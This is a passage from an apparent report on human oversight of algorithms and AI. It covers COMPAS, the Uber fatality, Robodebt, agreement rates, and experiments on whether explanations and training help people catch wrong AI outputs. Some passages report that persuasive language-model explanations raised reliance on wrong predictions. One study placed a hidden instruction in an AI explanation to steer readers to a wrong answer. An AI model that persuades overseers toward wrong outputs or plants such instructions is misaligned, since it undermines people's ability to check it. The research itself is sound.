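If officials and the public believe that a person will catch an algorithm's errors, they may accept one that they would otherwise reject. Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin on the COMPAS reoffending score. The court let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, finding that the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

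Green points out that this reasoning is self-defeating. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to change them. If the court did not trust COMPAS, it should have kept the tool out of sentencing until it improved.

Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the result as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare such reassurance to greenwashing. They advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it.

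### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also shift down to the person who works most directly with the system. In the first known US case of its kind, Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief disciplined two officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors, not the detective, had put it into use.

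Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Certification rules can cause this by counting an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the prescribed time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, under those rules only the pilot can have failed.

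On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but according to the official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact. Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which, Elish notes, would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

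The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. But it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had already had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Prosecutors decided in 2019 they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

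She was partly to blame, since she had a working brake and didn't watch the road. But Uber had switched off one safeguard and made a bored person the last one, and only she received a criminal penalty.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. She expects crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when a visible person was in charge and nobody yet knows the cause.

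### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, began with 528 people in Italy and Germany playing applicants for jobs and loans. These participants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

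The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Those with advice could see how the model graded each characteristic. The researchers warned the generic-model group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

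Participants followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, but they did not follow either very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

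The advice still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With a fair model they favoured neither, and with a generic model they favoured men. The generic models also increased discrimination against Italians, and the fair ones did not remove the bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences mattered as much with AI as without it. A weak influence across thousands of choices was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination, even though participants knew about the model's bias.

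The experiment was a hard test of oversight because nobody had the job of preventing discrimination and pay depended only on performance. The generic models were also more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 91 to 92% compared with 84.5% for the fair ones, so participants could earn more by following a discriminatory recommendation. The result is therefore weaker evidence about dedicated overseers, but many employees are in a similar position. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and found that these participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

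### When overseers know but cannot act

Better-informed staff could not have prevented some failures at public agencies. In Poland, for example, employment advisers were overworked, and some were not allowed to override the algorithm. At the exam regulator Ofqual, the EDPS notes, the external advisory group for the grading algorithm had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the error was made above the level of individual overseers. The scheme used a simple automatic calculation, not AI, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The scheme divided the annual income in her tax records, A$26,000, evenly across 26 fortnights. She then appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every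 fortnight for which she had reported nothing, and the government demanded money back.

Some front-line staff recognised the error and reported it, without effect. Some of the people above them knew too. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that the method probably did not comply with the law. But the 2015 budget included more than A$1 billion in expected savings from the scheme, and officials had a target to meet. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

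### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show that they were rubber-stamping. The EDPS, however, draws this kind of conclusion about Durham in England, where police used a tool to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. It calls Durham a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool. European and British data protection authorities likewise warn, in guidance that Green criticises, that a decision may count as solely automated if the person agrees with the machine too often.

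Agreement alone cannot show this. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and rejects 50, so she agrees with the tool 95% of the time. If $C$ of her rejections are justified, she leaves $50 - C$ of the original errors and adds $50 - C$ new ones, so the total is

$$100 - 2C.$$

If all 50 of the overseer's rejections are justified, no errors remain. If half are justified, 50 errors remain, and if she rejects outputs at random, the total rises to 95 on average. Her agreement rate is the same in all three cases. The radiologist who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs agrees with her tool less often, 87.5% of the time, but leaves 115 errors. Under a rule that required more disagreement, she would rank above the overseer who leaves none.

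In Poland, advisers changed fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's categories, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. That figure is suspicious given what else is known about the advisers' workload and managers. For VioGén, an investigator would need to know which accepted ratings were wrong, which is difficult to establish. If police protect a woman with a high rating and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. A better test would have officers rate a sample of cases before they see the system's rating, and would examine every low-rated case that ended in violence.

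### Making institutions justify the system first

Green wants governments to apply the main safeguard earlier, in two stages before an agency adopts the system. He doesn't want them to remove the overseer and let algorithms decide alone.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report explaining why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses are out of the question for him, including police face recognition, however accurate it becomes. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

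- If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm may do most of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide, and the algorithm should play a part only where research shows that it helps.

The agency must also show that its overseers can do their job. Green suggests experiments with ordinary people first, because these are quick and cheap to run, then experiments with the practitioners who will use the system, and monitoring after adoption.

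In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had such a procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report and discuss it at an open meeting before the city council votes.

An agency could pass the first stage with a misleading comparison. Suppose radiologists working alone make 150 errors in 1,000 scans, the tool alone makes 50, and the two together make 115. Adding the tool reduces the radiologists' errors, but the tool would make fewer than half as many without them. The agency's report would have to give all three figures to show both effects.

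The legal scholar Johann Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but warns against false certainty. Researchers can count deaths and injuries, but they can't test whether overseers protect fundamental rights until people agree on what a fair outcome is.

In a 2023 article, Laux proposed "institutionalised distrust" as a principle for designing oversight. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argues that democracies earn trust by building in distrust of those who hold power, through fixed terms, divided powers and independent courts. Overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and so may the people who check them. Laux would therefore require institutions to justify their arrangements, rotate auditors, make some decisions in groups, limit each institution's powers, let affected people appeal, and keep the process transparent. These principles can conflict.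 For example, rotating auditors may make them less likely to go easy on an AI company to keep its business, but it also gives them less time to learn how the company's systems work.

Robodebt is a difficult case for anyone who would rely on institutions instead of individuals. The agencies involved had lawyers, procedures and warnings, and a report written by the same officials might well have defended the scheme. The case does support Laux's emphasis on outside checks, since the government conceded in 2019 only after recipients had challenged their debts in court. Green's second stage could also have helped as an outside check, provided the reviewers saw the legal advice.

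### Redesigning the overseer's job

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these failures came from bad working conditions, which organisations can change. The Polish offices could have given advisers more time and a protected right to override. Uber could have left the Volvo's brakes on and supervised its operators. Green himself accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat, for instance by asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The law provides limited help, and *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the AI Act for lacking provisions on oversight by organisations and on how long oversight must last.

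Adding reviewers is an obvious remedy, but the result depends heavily on the rule for combining their judgements. Suppose each reviewer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the reviewers judge independently. On average:

| Who must reject an output to change it | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 95 | 115 |
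| Either of two | 42 | 180.5 | 188.5 |
| Both of two | 18 | 9.5 | 41.5 |
| At least two of three | 32.4 | 26.6 | 44.2 |

Laux doubts that two people gain much from pooling their judgement, so he would add a third reviewer to the two the AI Act requires for biometric matches. In this example, two reviewers who must agree leave the fewest errors. A third is still worth having in medicine, because three reviewers correct almost twice as many of the tool's mistakes as two do.

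The table assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. If they all see the tool's output first, or the second sees what the first decided, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements are always identical, every row of the table will be the same as the first. Laux also warns that groups can amplify their members' errors when they discuss a case. An organisation that pays for a second reviewer should therefore keep the two apart until both have answered.

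Feedback and guidance cost less. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right and did not know when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of results, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. Monitoring would also have detected the swing from favouring women to favouring men, which no participant could have seen in 12 choices.

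Researchers have begun to study what oversight work is like for the people who do it. In the 2025 workshops on marking student tests, Faas and colleagues found that overseers also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to exchange views with colleagues. They combined these wishes with a model from work psychology to produce twelve considerations for designing oversight interfaces. The model holds that good work is stimulating, lets people develop mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

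*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week, drawn from 159 statistics students' chats with an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they were unsure what the assistant should be doing. One tutor noticed having treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another.

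In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, receive comments on their feedback and message students directly. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors liked choosing which chats to review and discussing them with each other, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. But they still didn't know whether their corrections made a difference, and the assistant had changed in response to their feedback only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this missing link between an overseer's intervention and the system's behaviour.

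Both studies measured needs and experiences through workshops, and the second also used weekly meetings and questionnaires. Neither measured whether the overseers caught more errors. A tutor who finds the work less tedious may well read more carefully. To test this, the researchers would have to plant known mistakes in the conversations and count how many the tutors caught before and after the change.

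## Do explanations help people catch wrong AI outputs?

Supporters of transparency think overseers need to see why a system produced an output. If so, a radiologist who gets a reason with every flag should reject more of the wrong ones. The EDPS also expects reasons to help overseers. But supporters of testing doubt this, and if Ghassemi and her colleagues are right that an explanation cannot show whether a single output is correct, the reasons should make little difference to the radiologist, or even mislead her. Researchers have tested many times whether explanations help overseers, and most of the results are disappointing, though the exceptions suggest when they are useful.

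### Trust, accuracy and telling right from wrong

An explanation can increase people's trust in a system, make their decisions more accurate, or help them tell the system's wrong outputs from its right ones. Overseers need the third effect, and an explanation can have the first two without it.

Explanations can make a user more accurate without making her better at recognising errors. Suppose a tool gets 250 of 1,000 cases wrong. A user can't tell which, so she overrides 30% of all outputs at random. She corrects 75 errors but introduces 225, leaving 400. The vendor then adds explanations that sound convincing, so she trusts the tool more and overrides only 10%, still at random. She now corrects 25 errors and introduces 75, leaving 300. Her accuracy has risen from 60% to 70%, although she catches only a third as many of the tool's errors as before.

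Many experiments report figures that hide this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance (the share of wrong outputs that people accept, or one minus the hit rate), and only eight reported under-reliance (the share of correct outputs that people reject, or the false-alarm rate).

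Even these rates have a weakness. A person who agrees with a correct output may have reached the same answer alone, so the agreement says nothing about how she used the advice. Most of the 22 studies therefore ask for an answer before and after people see the AI's. Researchers can then look only at the cases in which the advice and the first answer conflicted:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those in which she started wrong and the AI was right.
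- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she kept her right answer, out of those in which she started right and the AI was wrong.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. They recorded people's answers before and after showing them the AI's suggestion, at first without any explanation. In 481 cases the person started wrong and the AI was right, and people switched to the right answer in 200 of them (42%). In 203 cases the person started right and the AI was wrong, and people kept their right answer in 109 of them (54%) and gave it up in the other 94.

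### Earlier experiments

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best choice). The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without AI and 0.356 with it. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 on its own, even though one in three of its recommendations was deliberately bad.

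Each recommendation came with no explanation or with one of three kinds. One highlighted four facts from the patient's history, another listed relevant prescribing rules, and the third was a placebo that said only that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Explanation | Score with a good recommendation | Score with a bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
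| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendations were bad, only the score of 0.262 was significantly lower than what clinicians scored on their own, and it was not significantly lower than the score with no explanation. None of the explanations protected clinicians from bad advice in this experiment, but the results don't show that highlighting facts made the advice more harmful.

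In many other early experiments, explanations seemed to help, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI's advice more often improves their results.

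Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, of whom about 100 completed each version of each task. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence beat both, at 89%. People who saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88%. Explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than confidence scores did on any of the three tasks, even when the researchers wrote them by hand.

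On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Even so, 70% of those who judged beer reviews with the best handwritten explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

Studies of explanations need a comparison group that sees the AI's output without an explanation. In the experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), most of the improvement in decisions came from the AI's predictions. The paper points out that without a group that saw only the predictions, the experiment would have suggested that explanations improve decisions.

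Schemmer and colleagues pooled the available results in a 2022 meta-analysis. According to Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that explanations worked better with text than with tables. The meta-analysis covered 44 studies from only nine papers, so many of its results share the same authors, tasks and participants.

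*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger meta-analysis, covers 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that software updates as new studies appear, now covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. In its latest run, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

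If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. A gain over unaided people is weak evidence that explanations help, because in many tasks people could have gained more by always accepting the AI's output.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent paragraph in support of any prediction, and such a paragraph might work better as an explanation than highlighted words or a bar chart. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants, who needed no expertise. Half used facts such as study time and absences to predict whether a secondary school student would pass a course, and the other half used census data to predict whether someone earned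 more than a certain income.

All participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter saw nothing else. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping it. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The model was right in roughly 67 to 69% of the student cases and 72 to 76% of the income cases.

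Explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), and differences between the four groups accounted for less than 1% of the variation between participants. But explanations changed how often people followed the model (p = 0.03, about 3% of the variation). People who read neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people who saw only predictions. With 80 people in each group, the difference comes to about 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The increase was smaller and statistically uncertain for persuasive explanations, and seemed smaller still for extreme ones, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off.

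Marusich and colleagues' separate analysis of right and wrong predictions suggests how people could follow a fairly good model more often without becoming more accurate. Participants who saw only predictions were noticeably more likely to follow right ones than wrong ones. Those who also saw explanations followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is tentative and needs further testing. About 30% of participants outperformed the model when they saw only predictions or neutral explanations, compared with 23% with the two persuasive styles, but this result is also tentative, and the difference could be due to chance.

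GPT-4o was already old when the results appeared. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models, compared the texts and expected similar results, but they did not test the new explanations on people. More capable models would make better predictions and perhaps more useful arguments, but their arguments for wrong predictions would probably also be more convincing.

### Judging the price of used cars

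Mishra and colleagues' result at first looks more favourable. Their 240 participants in Germany and Austria had all bought or assessed used cars before, but none was a professional dealer. Each judged whether the prices in 16 real listings, with photographs and technical details, were reasonable or too high. Three independent experts had supplied the right answers. Advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right exactly 75% of the time.

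The researchers varied two features of the advice. Half of the participants received written explanations. Separately, half saw the model's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict. The accuracy of the four groups was as follows.

| | Overall verdict only | Verdict split by source |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 63.9% | 66.9% |

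Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 33%. Mishra and colleagues describe this as an increase in appropriate reliance. However, they measure appropriate reliance by whether the final decision was right, so in a task with two possible answers it is the same as accuracy. Their more detailed figures show where the gain came from. Scaled to 1,000 listings, they give roughly these numbers:

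| | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 100 | 226 | 376 |
| With explanations | 94 | 190 | 346 |
| Always following the advice | 0 | 0 | 250 |

Participants who saw explanations made fewer errors because they overrode less of the right advice, not because they caught more of the wrong advice. They overrode 25.4% of right advice, compared with 30.1% without explanations, and 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0%, a difference well within chance. Their sensitivity ($d'$) was about 0.35, compared with 0.27 without explanations, and both are far below the radiologist's value of about 1.5 in the haemorrhage example. Someone who always followed the advice would have done better than all four groups.

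Splitting the advice by source had a clearer drawback. It made people follow more of the right advice (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but override less of the wrong advice (35.8% instead of 41.9%). Both effects occurred only when the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict. In those cases, people who could see the agreement overrode 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. When the sources disagreed, showing the disagreement made no difference.

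Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, but both verdicts came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice. The researchers had also chosen the car listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed, so disagreement gave participants no information about whether the advice was right. In other settings disagreement can warn of an error, as it did when Fang and colleagues compared a haemorrhage tool with five other models. People might learn to use such a warning, particularly if someone told them how often it was justified.

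### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a way to reconcile these results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In many earlier experiments, explanations saved no effort. For example, reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much work as reading the passage.

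In five studies, 731 online participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path made no difference, since people could easily solve these themselves. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where following a coloured line is quicker than solving the maze, people with the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") did not help even in the large mazes, because people had to trace them square by square. When the researchers changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall, 15 participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer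 earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $L$ the cost of accepting a wrong one and $c$ the cost of a check that reliably reveals the error. Checking is worth the effort when $c < eL$. An explanation that reduces the cost from $c_{\text{redo}}$ to $c_{\text{check}}$ therefore changes what a sensible person does only if

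$$c_{\text{check}} < eL < c_{\text{redo}}.$$

Suppose an AI system reads a 60-page contract and reports that the notice period is 90 days. Suppose also that 5% of such answers are wrong, and that each wrong one creates five hours of extra work for the company. Checking an answer is then worthwhile only if it takes at most 15 minutes. Reading the whole contract would take an hour, so a busy employee will reasonably accept the answer unchecked. If the system explains its answer by pointing to clause 14 on page 37, she can look it up in a minute. If the clause says 60 days, she catches the error without knowing anything about how the system works. But if a later clause changes the notice period for this customer, the reference to clause 14 won't lead her to it.

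In the student task, by contrast, confirming the explanation doesn't confirm the prediction. One of the students in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues was 17, studied five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and had two absences. Suppose the model predicts that he passed and writes that steady study and a clean record point to success. The reader can quickly confirm these facts because they are already in the table. But they don't show whether he passed, and the explanation would sound just as plausible if he had failed. To check the prediction, the reader has to weigh all the facts herself, which is the original task, after already spending time on the explanation. The used-car explanations had the same weakness because they described how the model had judged the car but added no new evidence about it.

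*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify an answer. This helps define the kind of transparency an overseer needs. A page reference, a calculation she can repeat or a pointer to the defective part is useful even if it has little to do with how the system reached its answer. Even a perfectly faithful account of the system's reasoning may be useless to her if she can't compare it with anything.

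### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence from professionals fits this account. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. In one, 48 factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and half also saw the heatmap.

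| | Wrong outputs rejected, without and with heatmap | Correct outputs rejected, without and with heatmap | Approximate $d'$, without and with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 86.4%, 96.9% | 6.5%, 1.4% | 2.6, 4.1 |
| Radiologists | 57.7%, 50.8% | 27.6%, 17.9% | 0.8, 0.9 |

The heatmap made the factory workers better in both respects, and nearly three quarters of those who had it outperformed the AI alone. The radiologists became more accurate overall, but in much the same way as the car buyers. They rejected far fewer correct outputs and somewhat fewer wrong ones. (The $d'$ values come from group averages, so they are only rough.)

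A plausible reason is that the factory workers' task was easier to check. They had a picture of a faultless product beside each image. If the heatmap marked a corner of the circuit board, they could compare that corner with the picture and see whether a component was missing. A heatmap on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion, which is usually the hard part. Senoner and colleagues did not design the experiments to test this, and the tasks differed in other ways, such as the factory's AI being much more accurate. The workers were no faster with the heatmap, at about five seconds per image, so any effort it saved went into better checks.

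People can benefit from an explanation only if they look at it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) had online participants predict which university students would drop out. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants shown it did not comply. That figure probably overstates how many people overlooked the explanation, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already answered correctly and the AI agreed.

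Participants also spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own first answer as when it didn't. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes errors that the person and the AI share harder to catch. If a radiologist overlooks a bleed and the tool misses it too, she has little reason to read the explanation, and an explanation of why there is no bleed is unlikely to change her mind.

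An organisation can force people to engage, for instance by making them wait or give their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list such measures among the few that improved reliance, while common kinds of explanation mostly had no effect. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in one well-known experiment, forcing engagement also made people reject more correct outputs, and participants did best with the designs they liked least.

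### What the experiments can say about professionals

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, and in seven the AI was simulated. Almost half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. An experienced radiologist has knowledge that a paid online volunteer lacks, so she may notice when the AI's explanation makes no medical sense. She also has more at stake than 50 cents, which should make her check more often. But she may have hundreds of scans to read, and unlike participants in several of the experiments, she isn't told after each one whether she was right.

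The conditions also differ in how often the AI is wrong. In most of these experiments, it was wrong in 15 to 35% of cases, so participants had good reason to be alert. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the benefit of each check is several times smaller, and even a quick check may seem pointless. The experiments may therefore overstate how much explanations help in practice.

The results from professionals are mixed. Explanations helped the factory workers catch errors, made no clear difference to the clinicians choosing antidepressants, and made the radiologists follow the AI more. The lay experiments don't rule out explanations helping experts, but expertise alone clearly isn't enough to make explanations work. The studies of radiologists and clinicians are the closest comparison for the haemorrhage tool, and they give a hospital little reason to expect heatmaps to help its staff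 catch more of the bleeds the tool misses.

The effort of checking is the most promising explanation of this pattern, but it is too easy to apply after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighted paths would also help in medium-sized, 25-by-25 mazes. The paths didn't help, and the researchers suggested that these mazes were perhaps not hard enough. If anyone can say afterwards that a task was too easy or that an explanation took too much effort to use, no result can count against the theory.

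A better experiment would first measure how long professionals take to do their normal task without AI, and how long they take to confirm or refute an output with each kind of explanation. Researchers would then randomly assign the professionals to see the output with a confidence score alone, a placebo explanation, an ordinary explanation such as a heatmap, or an explanation designed for quick checking. The tasks should include some where checking is much quicker than redoing the work and some where it isn't. If the account is right, professionals will catch a larger share of wrong outputs without raising more false alarms where the measured time saving is large, but will catch hardly any more where it is small.

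Such an experiment would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 350 wrong outputs in each group. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 7,000 outputs per group, and more once they allow for differences between readers. They could save money by adding errors, but then participants would be more suspicious than they are at work. A hospital network or a large manufacturer could instead run the comparison during normal operation, with a second expert checking the results before anyone is harmed. Until someone does this, a vendor who claims that an explanation improves oversight should at least report both rates, with and without the explanation, for the people who will use the tool.

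## Does training improve oversight, and does the skill last?

If trained overseers matter most, trained people should reject wrong outputs more often than untrained people, without also rejecting correct ones more often. To test this, researchers have to show the same outputs to a trained group and an untrained one. A widely reported trial of trained doctors had no untrained group. Two recent studies had one, but they tested school pupils.

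### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan for the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half could consult the model's normal, correct advice. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

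Doctors given correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three cases, where the errors lowered scores by about 28 points per case.

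So doctors can complete a fairly long course on AI and still be vulnerable to AI errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 40 points on the flawed cases, or the same 28. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect help to the first group rather than harm to the second.

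Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. When reading alone, they typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but with the AI they found only 39%. The study was small and included far more AI errors than normal work would, but the experts in it did worse with a wrong AI output than with none.

### Trained and untrained pupils

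In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave Estonian pupils in their final school year one of two texts. The longer one explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, and pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The shorter one contained only general information. The 36 pupils in the analysis then attempted eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

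| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
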